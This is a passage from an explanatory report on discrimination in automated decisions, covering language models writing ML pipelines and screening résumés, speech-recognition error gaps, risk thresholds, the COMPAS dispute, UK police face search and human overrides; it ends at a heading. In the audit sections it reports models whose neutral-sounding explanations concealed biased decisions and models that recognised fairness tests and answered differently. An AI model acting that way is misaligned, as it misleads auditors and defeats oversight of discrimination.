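Programmers increasingly use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to write the code that trains a prediction model. Nobody in the organisation may then have consciously chosen the inputs. In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models to write complete machine-learning programs, known as pipelines, for seven tasks, including predicting creditworthiness, employee performance and reoffending. Each request listed the available information and let the language model use any of it.

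On average, about 88 percent of the pipelines used an available sensitive attribute, such as race, sex or age, as an input. When the researchers asked for simple if-statements instead of a trained model, the figure was about 59 percent. Many earlier tests for bias in code used only if-statements, so they probably understated the problem.

The language models were selective about which attributes they used. Llama 3.3 70B used 89 percent of the sensitive attributes but only 11 percent of the irrelevant ones, such as a person's favourite colour. Offering more alternatives sharply reduced its use of sensitive attributes in if-statements but barely changed it in pipelines. With five other attributes available, the model put sensitive attributes in 90 percent of its if-statements and 95 percent of its pipelines. With 90 others, the figures were 20 and 93 percent.

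A general instruction to avoid bias had little effect. Explicitly forbidding sensitive attributes and telling the model to think step by step worked best, but pipelines still contained sensitive attributes more often than if-statements did. Yet the models were about equally good at spotting these attributes in both kinds of code, which suggests checking the finished program separately.

Bui and colleagues did not train the resulting models or test their decisions, so they measured only a risk of discrimination. They treat leaving out sensitive attributes as a basic principle of fairness, but the reference letters show that this can make predictions less fair. Still, in the sample of code they read, they found no case where a sensitive attribute was used to correct a bias. A lender that ran such a program with race among the inputs could commit disparate treatment even if no one had decided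 to use race.

### Language models that read résumés

Language models can also screen applicants directly. Their input is the whole résumé, including the name, rather than a table of variables. Researchers test them the way economists have long tested employers, by submitting matching applications under different names. In the largest recent field experiment on US employers, with about 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a response by 2.1 percentage points.

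An influential early audit of language models found a preference in the same direction. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) describes the audit, which the researchers had published in 2024. They put 80 names on 554 résumés and used three models to compare them with 571 job descriptions. The models converted each document into a list of numbers, and the researchers selected the 10 percent of résumés whose numbers were most similar to the job's. The selections favored white names in 85.1 percent of the tests and Black names in 8.6 percent. They favored men's names in 51.9 percent and women's in 11.1 percent. They never favored Black men's names over white men's.

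These percentages measure how often one group led, not by how much. The white names were also about 5.5 times as common in ordinary text as the Black men's names, a difference the researchers chose in order to reflect the US population. Some of the preference may therefore have been for familiar names. The models also ranked documents by similarity, which is a different task from a chatbot advising whether to interview someone.

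Newer chat models often lean the other way. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models using real job postings and pairs of fictitious applicants who differed only in name. Each model answered yes or no to a phone interview for 24,024 pairs of Black and white applicants. The table shows results for five of the models.

| Model | Released | Gap in interview rates between white and Black names |
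|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 points in favour of white names |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | No significant gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | No significant gap |

Most decisions did not depend on the name. GPT-3.5-turbo treated the two applicants differently in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs, choosing only the white applicant in 953 and only the Black applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs accounts for the gap of 2.12 percentage points.

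Nine of the 13 models released in 2024 or later significantly favoured Black names, although two of those results are no longer significant after a strict correction for running many tests. None significantly favoured white names. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train models to behave better caused the reversal. This is plausible, but the comparison over time relies on a single model from 2023. Favouring Black or female applicants is no defence for an employer, because US employment law protects white people and men from disparate treatment too.

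### How context and the task change the result

An employer might try to prevent either preference by telling the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, included such an instruction in every test. The instruction worked when the model received little more than a résumé. They then added details a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and a rule to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written explanations sounded neutral and did not reveal the bias.

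Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes a résumé. They compared these numbers for text about different groups to find a direction that separated, for example, Black people from white people. If **v** is the model's internal list of numbers, **u** is that direction (with length 1) and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups along it, the correction is

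**v**′ = **v** + (*b* − **v** · **u**)**u**

The correction gives every applicant the same midpoint value along that direction and leaves the rest of the list unchanged. It reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. Accuracy on a general test of knowledge fell by less than half a percent for two models, and by 1 to 3.7 percent for the Gemma-3 models. An employer that rents a model over the internet generally can't make this correction because it has no access to the internal numbers.

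The direction of a gap can also depend on what the model has to decide. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in several versions with the same work history, education and skills. They ran each model once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations, estimates for the male versions averaged 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher, or about $590 to $1,690 a year on a $60,000 salary.

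The male and female versions differed in wording as well as name. The men's résumés used words such as "decisive" and the women's "empathetic", because people often describe men and women this way. In a further test on 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues varied the name, title and pronouns separately from the wording. Male-typed wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, but a male name, title and pronouns did so in only four. An employer that removed names and pronouns would still leave the effect of wording, which was larger and more consistent.

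### Clues that survive anonymisation

Removing names from résumés leaves many other clues to race. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models still showed racial bias. The colleges also differ in prestige, but the correction for race reduced the gap, which suggests that race was at least partly responsible.

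*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on anonymous résumés written for jobs in Singapore. The résumés differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. A model could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from languages alone, while activities and hobbies mostly revealed gender. The models tended to rank Chinese and Caucasian men highest, and Malay and Indian women near the bottom. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably reduce these differences.

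Some of these details may be relevant to a job. A robotics club, for example, suggests technical interest. But when Tan and colleagues changed only the language, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models they tested, even though none of the job advertisements required Chinese. The result shows that anonymous résumés can still lead to an ethnic disparity. It doesn't prove that the models were responding to ethnicity, because a screener might value Mandarin in a country where most people are ethnically Chinese.

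Listing English as the only language does not hide a person's background either. In *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026), every résumé listed only English, yet nine models identified the background suggested by the applicant's community work and interests 76 percent of the time. When the clues were subtle, they identified it 9 to 69 percent of the time, depending on the model. But the clues had almost no effect on the scores, and any consistent difference from Anglo applicants was less than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale.

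A model's output can therefore show that it has detected someone's background without treating that person worse. This result is less reassuring for borderline applicants, because Chen and Xiao wrote every résumé to meet all the mandatory requirements, and most of the models shortlisted everyone. Tan and colleagues gave their applicants small weaknesses and counted who got the top score for each job, so even a tiny difference in scores could change the result.

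Dialect may have a different effect from names. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and others in which language models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English. The models gave more favorable responses when the text stated a person's race than when only the dialect suggested it. A model could therefore pass an audit based on names and still rate an applicant lower because of her dialect.

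### When the audit creates the gap

Some reported gaps come from the way researchers ask the question. Chen and Xiao had models choose the better résumé in each pair. When the researchers prohibited ties, a minority group in one comparison appeared to be selected at 0.39 times the Anglo rate, far below the four-fifths rule of thumb. The models had mostly chosen whichever résumé came first. When the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models rated at least 94 percent of the pairs equal, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

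Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, made 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated, approved or ranked applicants for jobs, loans and emergency care. None of the 36 planned comparisons between names showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Before that correction, applicants with Black names were rated 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale. In rankings of four people, being listed first improved an applicant's position by 0.11 places, at least as much as any effect of race or gender.

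An audit may also reveal little if the model recognizes it as one. When Vohra and Ravikiran submitted four applications that differed only in the applicant's name, the models always declared a tie, as they did when only a hobby differed. When asked the purpose of such a request, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. The researchers therefore relied on sets of applicants with different qualifications, in which each race appeared equally often at every level of quality. The models rarely described these as tests.

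This is good evidence that names alone now make little difference in short, plain prompts. It doesn't contradict Karvonen and Marks, who found gaps only after they added details about the employer. To learn how its own system behaves, an employer has to test it with its own instructions, job descriptions and form of decision, and compare the same applications across groups. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks, applications with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but almost all of the difference vanished when they accounted for those names having appeared on different applications.

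### Misheard speech

The models in the résumé audits received accurate text. A system can also start from an error, such as an incorrect transcript of an applicant's speech or a face matched to the wrong person. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compares nine speech-recognition systems by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken.

| System | White speakers | Black speakers | Ratio |
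|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2-large | 26.3% | 41.6% | 1.6 |
| whisper-large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 1.1 |
| granite-speech-3.3-8b | 7.6% | 12.1% | 1.6 |
| qwen3-asr-1.7b | 2.8% | 8.5% | 3.0 |

The most accurate system in the table has the largest ratio. Its error rates are lower for both groups than those of the other three, so it would transcribe a Black applicant more accurately than whisper-large-v3, which has a smaller ratio. But if employers compare applicants, the ratio matters too. In a 500-word interview answer, the qwen system would make about 14 errors for a typical white speaker and 43 for a typical Black speaker. A model that scored the transcript could treat those errors as the applicant's own.

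Part of the difference may come from grammar. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) examines five systems that got between 28.5 and 56.4 percent of words wrong in conversations. Leaving out "is" or "are", a feature of the dialect heard in "she working", raised the error rate in all five. Shortening a group of consonants, as in "tes" for "test", had a smaller effect, reliable in only three. Adding recordings of different accents to the training data may therefore not be enough if the recordings all use standard grammar.

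Even with perfect transcripts, a system could score groups differently. Tan and colleagues cite research in which language models rated transcripts of Indian job interviews lower than British ones because of how people spoke, not because of any explicit mention of who they were. An employer has to test the transcription and the scoring separately, since better speech recognition would fix only the transcription.

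## Turning scores into decisions

A score has no effect on anyone until someone decides what happens to the people who get it. The invented bank refuses applicants whose estimated risk of default is above 25 percent. Suppose it gains *G* on a loan that the borrower repays and loses *L* on one that defaults. Refusing an applicant with risk *r* saves money when

*r* × *L* > (1 − *r*) × *G*

which is the same as *r* > *G*/(*G* + *L*). A threshold of 25 percent therefore makes sense if a default costs three times as much as a good loan earns. A bank that also counted the harm to the reliable borrowers it turns away would set the threshold higher.

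Many organisations never calculate a threshold like this. They can handle a limited number of cases and work down the ranking until they reach that number, as the IRS does with audits. The threshold is then the score at which they stop, so each person's outcome depends on who else is in the ranking.

### One set of scores, several disparities

Suppose the scores in the bank's trial were accurate and fell into four bands.

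| Estimated risk | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 735 | 370 |
| 22% | 115 | 330 |
| 30% | 100 | 200 |
| 60% | 50 | 100 |

At the 25 percent threshold, these bands give the same results as the trial. Other thresholds would give very different results from the same scores.

| Threshold | Refused, A | Refused, B | Ratio of approval rates | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B |
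|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26.5% | 63% | 0.50 | 20% | 54.7% |
| 25% | 15% | 30% | 0.82 | 10% | 22.5% |
| 35% | 5% | 10% | 0.95 | 2.2% | 5% |

Group B has a large cluster of applicants with scores of 22 percent, just under the bank's threshold. Lowering the threshold by five points would refuse all of them and reduce group B's approval rate to far below four-fifths of group A's. Raising it to 35 percent would make the approval rates almost equal, but the bank would still refuse people from group B twice as often as people from group A.

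A budget can do the same thing. The 25 percent threshold approves 1,550 applicants. If the bank had money for only 1,000 loans, it would lend only to people in the 2 percent band and might draw lots among them. Group A would get about 665 loans and group B about 335, a ratio of 0.50 again. Whoever cut the budget would have greatly changed the disparity, probably without seeing any figures on race.

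The bank could instead reserve 775 of its 1,550 loans for each group. It would then turn away 75 people from group A with a risk of 22 percent and lend to 75 from group B with a risk of 30 percent. Expected defaults would rise from 120 to 126, so the change would cost the bank little. But if A and B were racial groups, reserving loans this way would be disparate treatment. In 1991, Congress specifically barred employers from using different cut-off scores on job tests according to race or sex.

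### Why equal precision can produce unequal errors

In the bank's trial, the system had the same detection rate (the share of defaulters it flagged) and the same precision (the share of flagged people who defaulted) in both groups, yet its false positive rate was more than twice as high for group B. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained how this can happen in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017).

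Take a group of *n* people with base rate *p*.

- The system correctly flags *n* × *p* × detection people.
- For each correct flag there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones.
- The wrong flags all fall on the *n*(1 − *p*) people without the outcome.

Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of people without the outcome gives

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × detection

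Group size cancels out, leaving the base rate. Suppose a system has 75 percent precision and a 60 percent detection rate in each of two groups of 1,000.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Three in four flagged people in each group have the outcome, so a flag is equally reliable in both. But someone without the outcome is four times as likely to be flagged in the group with the higher base rate. To lower that group's false positive rate from 20 to 5 percent, the system would have to cut its wrong flags there from 100 to 25. If precision stayed at 75 percent, it could then make only 75 correct flags, and its detection rate would drop from 60 to 15 percent. If detection stayed at 60 percent, precision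 would have to rise to 92 percent, and a flag would be more reliable in this group than in the other.

### The COMPAS dispute

This arithmetic settled part of a public argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of defendants in Broward County, Florida, where judges saw the scores when deciding whom to release before trial. ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more as a flag and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years.

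| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica found that the false positive rates differed: Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, correctly replied that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups, as measured by precision (the share of flagged defendants who reoffended).

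Chouldechova's identity shows where the difference comes from. The recorded reoffending rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, which by itself would make the false positive rate 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also detected 72 percent of Black reoffenders and 52 percent of white reoffenders, which multiplies the ratio by 1.38. Its slightly higher precision for Black defendants multiplies it by 0.85. The product is 1.9, the ratio ProPublica found.

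So Northpointe couldn't have equalised the false positive rates just by removing a racial penalty from the score, if there was one. It would have had to accept unequal precision, unequal detection or both, unless the recorded base rates changed. But those rates count people the police caught, and the drug arrests in Oakland show how much such records can differ from actual behaviour. The identity holds for any labels, accurate or not, so it can't show that the base rates are right.

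### Scores without a threshold

Perhaps the trouble comes from squeezing a ten-point score into a yes or no. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan ruled this out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions that a fair score might meet:

- Among people in either group with a score of 30 percent, 30 percent have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. This is called calibration.
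- People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. The core of the proof is short. Let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it. In a calibrated system, a group's average score equals its base rate *p*, so

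(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*

and therefore *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*). With a base rate of 50 percent, *x* equals 1 − *y*. With a base rate of 20 percent, *x* equals a quarter of 1 − *y*. The two groups can share the same *x* and *y* only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means that everyone with the outcome scores 100 percent and everyone else scores zero. They also proved that meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

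This theorem doesn't determine how large the disparity in errors must be, so it can't excuse every disparity, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. If precision in the example with base rates of 50 and 20 percent rose from 75 to 95 percent, the false positive rates would be 3.2 and 0.8 percent. The first would still be four times the second, but the gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to 2.4. An organisation that could get better information about each person therefore has a weak case for calling a 15-point gap mathematically unavoidable.

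### Which measure should count

If the measures can't all be equal, somebody has to choose among them. Sam Corbett-Davies, Emma Pierson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017), favour applying the same threshold to accurate risk estimates for everybody. They estimated from the Broward County data that equalising false positive rates would raise violent crime by released defendants by about 7 percent, because courts would have to release some higher-risk people and detain lower-risk ones. The estimate relies on recorded violent offences, which policing probably distorts less than it does drug arrests.

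There is also a technical reason to distrust false positive rates. Suppose police started arresting another 500 people from the group with a 50 percent base rate, none of whom would reoffend, and the system correctly gave them all low scores. The false positive rate would fall from 20 percent (100 of 500) to 10 percent (100 of 1,000). The 100 people wrongly flagged would be no better off, and 500 more people would have been arrested.

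In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden imagines people who each hold a coin labelled with its exact chance of landing heads and are sent at random to one of two rooms. A system predicts each toss from the label and ignores the room. Nothing about this seems unfair to anyone, but if the rooms happen to hold different mixes of coins, the error rates will differ between them. Of the statistical criteria Hedden considers, calibration is the only one that the example doesn't rule out as a requirement for fairness.

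The example is a convincing argument that unequal error rates do not prove unfairness. It is less helpful with COMPAS, because no label gives a defendant's true risk, and the label that exists may partly reflect past policing.

Calibration also has a weakness, which Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel describe in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). If a lender ignores applicants' incomes and scores everyone by their neighbourhood's average risk, the scores will be calibrated, but the lender will refuse reliable borrowers in poor areas, much like the good applicants from school B. The health-care algorithm was also roughly calibrated for both races, but it predicted the wrong target.

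Deborah Hellman, a law professor, defends the use of error rates in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that precision is relevant to what a judge should believe about a flagged person, while error rates are relevant to what the judge should do, because they describe how the harm from mistakes falls on each group. A large difference in error rates is therefore a reason to suspect unfairness and look for its cause, though it isn't proof. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro, proposes a narrower requirement that people who deserve the good outcome, such as borrowers who would repay, have the same chance of getting it in every group.

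Some people would instead equalise selection rates across groups. This makes the most sense where the recorded base rates result from injustice or faulty measurement, and the least where the groups really differ in something the decision must respond to, such as illness.

Hellman's position seems the most useful to an investigator because it treats a gap in error rates as a reason to look for the cause. That cause may be a difference in base rates, a bad label or a system that works worse for one group. Police face searches in the UK are an example of the last.

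### Testing the UK's police face search

British police can compare a photograph of an unknown person, often from CCTV or a phone, with about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody. The software, made by Cognitec, gives each custody photograph a similarity score and returns those above a threshold. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned a test of the software, described in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

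The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, film extras and police cadets. Some were formal, custody-style portraits, while others were selfies or ordinary phone and camera pictures. The database held about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men. In 3,513 searches, the database also held a photograph of the volunteer, so the software should have found it. In 3,914 searches, it held none, so any match above the threshold was false.

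With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But when the person isn't in the database, the closest match will always be a stranger, and only a threshold can make the software return nothing.

| Threshold | True matches found | False positives, White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
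| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black men was 0.4 percent, so the overall rate for Black people came almost entirely from women. The rate also varied by age, with 5.2 percent for people in their twenties and 0.1 percent for those aged 42 and over.

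The difference between Black and White subjects is far too large to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain. The test included 60 Black women, and the standard error on their 9.9 percent rate was 2.6 points. The 0.04 percent rate for White subjects probably reflects a single false match. The ratio of more than 100 to 1 could therefore be very different with other volunteers.

Base rates largely explain the gap in COMPAS, but they can't explain this one. The laboratory measured false positives only in searches for people who were not in the database, so the share of such people in each group doesn't affect the result. The software gives these people higher similarity scores in some groups than in others, and one possible reason is a shortage of faces from the higher-scoring groups in the training photographs. Precision also differs between groups. If half the people the police searched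 for were in the database, then at 0.80 about one in 19 searches for Black subjects that returned a match would be for somebody who wasn't in it, compared with about one in 2,500 for White subjects. The software therefore does badly on both ProPublica's measure and Northpointe's, even though at 0.80 it found slightly more of the true matches for Black subjects (99.2 percent) than for White subjects (98.7 percent).

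A threshold of 0.90 eliminated false positives in the test, but the disparity then appeared in missed matches. At that threshold, the software found 97.9 percent of true matches for Asian subjects, 91.3 percent for White subjects and 86.9 percent for Black subjects. Police use the system to investigate crimes and to identify missing and dead people, so a missed match may leave a crime unsolved or a family without news.

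### Who bears a false match

A false match in a face recognition search can make a suspect of someone in the database who looks like the person in the searched photograph. The person in the photograph isn't harmed, and may even benefit if guilty. The wrongly matched person is usually of the same race and sex as the person in the photograph, so false matches to photographs of Black women mostly bring other Black women under suspicion.

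The mix of photographs that police search for also affects who is falsely matched. With equal numbers from each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37 percent of the top-ranked false matches. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to resemble arrests in England and Wales, the figure fell to 9 percent. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

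That is true of the number of false matches, but it makes the algorithm look better than it should. Black women account for about 1 percent of the arrests in that calculation but 9 percent of the false matches, while white men account for 69 percent of the arrests and 29 percent of the false matches.

Real searches probably also go wrong more often than the test searches did at the same threshold. The police database is about 100 times the size of the test database, so each search has many more chances to find a lookalike, and few CCTV pictures are as clear as an actor's selfie.

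### The threshold that lasted a month

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the government published the test. Wilding and Boffey describe what followed, partly from internal documents, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, written for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the next month.

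The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test gives a figure of around 25,000 searches a month. At that volume, the stricter setting would have removed possible matches from about 10,500 searches a month. How serious a loss that would have been depends on how many of those matches were correct.

Suppose real searches at the 0.90 threshold had performed as they did in the laboratory, finding 91.9 percent of true matches and no false ones. A match rate of 14 percent would then mean that about 15 percent of the people searched for were in the database. About 41 of the original 56 percentage points would have been false matches, and the higher threshold would have removed almost no true ones. But blurred pictures may get low scores even when the match is correct, in which case the police lost many real suspects. Nobody can tell which happened from the number of leads alone. To find out, forces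 would have had to follow up a sample of the matches that the higher threshold removed and record how many were correct.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use, but it is probably 0.80 or below. The Home Office says the operational setting finds a true match in over 99 percent of searches where one exists. In the laboratory's test, overall detection reached 99.0 percent at 0.80 and was higher only at lower thresholds. At 0.80 or below, the false positive rate for Black women was at least 9.9 percent. The Home Office describes this as a bias that arises "in a limited set of circumstances".

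Its main defence is that a trained operator and an investigating officer must review every match, so the quality of their review is very important. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a false match. Outside scrutiny came late. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, complained that nobody had told it about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

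### Waiting for the replacement

In December 2025 the government responded with a new algorithm made by Idemia, which the National Physical Laboratory evaluated in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). The Home Office said police could use it at settings with no significant difference between groups. It planned operational tests for early 2026 and expected the algorithm to enter service that year.

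The new algorithm did not arrive in time. On 4 November 2026, the Home Office announced in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that police forces could begin to adopt it in 2027. The Home Office called the algorithm "without bias" but gave no results from operational use.

A newer version of the old software might have helped in the meantime. The police database runs version 5.5, while the current version is 5.9. Cognitec told Biometric Update that its upgrades had greatly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*), but this is the vendor's own claim, and the laboratory tested only version 5.5.

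Police continued searching at much the same pace. They ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 percent returned at least one possible match, according to an inspectorate report summarised in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that the inspectors also found custody photographs that forces should have deleted. Some people may therefore have been at risk of a false match when they should no longer have been in the database.

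A finding of "no significant difference" also doesn't rule out a difference that matters in practice. In the Cognitec test, the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.85 was 1.2 percent for Black women and zero for White women, but there were too few volunteers for the laboratory to treat the difference as statistically significant. A difference of that size could matter in a system that handles hundreds of thousands of searches a year.

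The government has also promised that police technology will have to pass independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. These tests will mean little unless they use the same threshold as officers. The same Cognitec software returned no false matches at a threshold of 0.90, but at 0.70 it returned them in 71.6 percent of searches for Black women who weren't in the database.

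## How people respond to the recommendation

The Home Office defends the police face search mainly by saying that a trained person reviews every match. The invented bank has a similar safeguard, since its loan officers can override the system. How much protection this gives depends on how the officers respond to the flags.

Suppose the system flags 40 percent of applicants in each of two equally large groups. Officers lift 30 percent of the flags in group A and 10 percent of those in group B, so the bank refuses

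- 40 × (1 − 0.3) = 28 percent of group A
- 40 × (1 − 0.1) = 36 percent of group B

The model flags both groups at the same rate, and the overall override rate of 20 percent looks unremarkable, but the officers refuse loans to 36 percent of group B and 28 percent of group A. The refusal rates would be the same if a biased model had flagged the groups at those rates and the officers had copied every recommendation, but a better model would help only in that case.

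Loan officers can also treat a flag as a reason to look again, perhaps by asking about an old debt. The number of refusals may then stay the same while different people get loans. Researchers have found that people copied recommendations in a hiring experiment, overrode them selectively in American courts, and shifted their attention in response to them in a child-protection agency.

### Copying biased advice about job applicants

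Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) looked for it in hiring decisions. They recruited US residents online and asked them to screen candidates for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were qualified white men, and two were equally qualified men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was an unqualified decoy. Because four qualified candidates were competing for three places, any choice that left out the decoy gave one group two places and the other one. The final data cover 528 participants and 1,526 choices.

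The researchers set the bias in the advice themselves instead of using a working AI system. They based the moderate level of bias on the preferences of three real language models. The table shows how often the advice favoured white candidates and how often participants gave them two of the three places.

| Simulated advice | High-paid jobs: advice | High-paid jobs: participants | Low-paid jobs: advice | Low-paid jobs: participants |
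|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Recommends only white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Recommends only the other group | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Without advice, participants chose the two groups about equally often, although the 41 percent for low-paid jobs could reflect a modest preference that the experiment was too small to detect. When the advice was moderately biased, they reproduced its bias almost exactly, and when it was completely one-sided, they resisted it only a little.

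The 90 percent figure is how often white candidates got the extra place, not their share of all the places. The group that got the extra place had both its candidates interviewed, and the other group had one of its two. A white candidate's chance of an interview was therefore 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95 percent, and an equally qualified candidate from the other group had a 55 percent chance. The ratio is 0.58, well below the four-fifths rule of thumb.

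People who dismissed the advice were sometimes still influenced by it. When one-sided advice matched a familiar stereotype, recommending white candidates for high-paid jobs and others for low-paid ones, participants who called the advice unimportant changed their choices by only 4 percent on average. When the advice reversed the stereotype, they changed their choices by 49 percent. They may have noticed the bias more easily when it matched the stereotype.

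The experiment made the advice unusually easy to follow. All four candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following it, and none of them had to work with the person hired. A recruiter who sees one clearly stronger résumé might resist the advice. Most participants had little or no hiring experience, and they always chose without advice first, so practice or tiredness could account for some of the change. Wilson and colleagues also discarded 429 choices because of an error in the recommendations. But participants' preference reversed when the advice did, which practice can't explain. The result is strong evidence that biased advice can decide close cases, which are common in hiring. The researchers also cite a survey in which only 21 percent of companies rejected applicants without human review.

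### Kentucky's bail law

Judges often ignore the system's recommendation. After an arrest in the United States, a judge may release the defendant without payment or set money bail, which the defendant must post to leave jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man who could not pay $7,500 bail and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

Kentucky's pretrial officers scored defendants with a checklist. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and a lack of verified income added one. Totals of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. In June 2011 a new law required judges to consider the risk level. By default, they could not require money from low- and moderate-risk defendants, but they could override this rule by giving a reason. A few words on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

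*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) compared 383,080 bail decisions about men from before and after the change. Judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk level, and the racial gap in release without money bail grew. The checklist did not change, so the increase came from how judges used it.

Much of the gap among low-risk defendants arose because judges in whiter counties followed the new default more often. This can create a disparity even if each judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose one judge follows the default for 60 percent of defendants of any race and another for 40 percent. If 80 percent of white defendants but only 30 percent of Black defendants appear before the first judge, the judges follow the default for 56 percent of white defendants (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40) and 46 percent of Black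 defendants (0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40).

Among moderate-risk defendants, a racial gap remained when Albright compared decisions by the same judge in the same month and controlled for charges and criminal history. One possible reason is that a coarse label like "moderate" omits details, and some judges may guess at them using assumptions about race. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because judges may have heard things on the phone that the court data do not record.

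### Advice that shifts the blame

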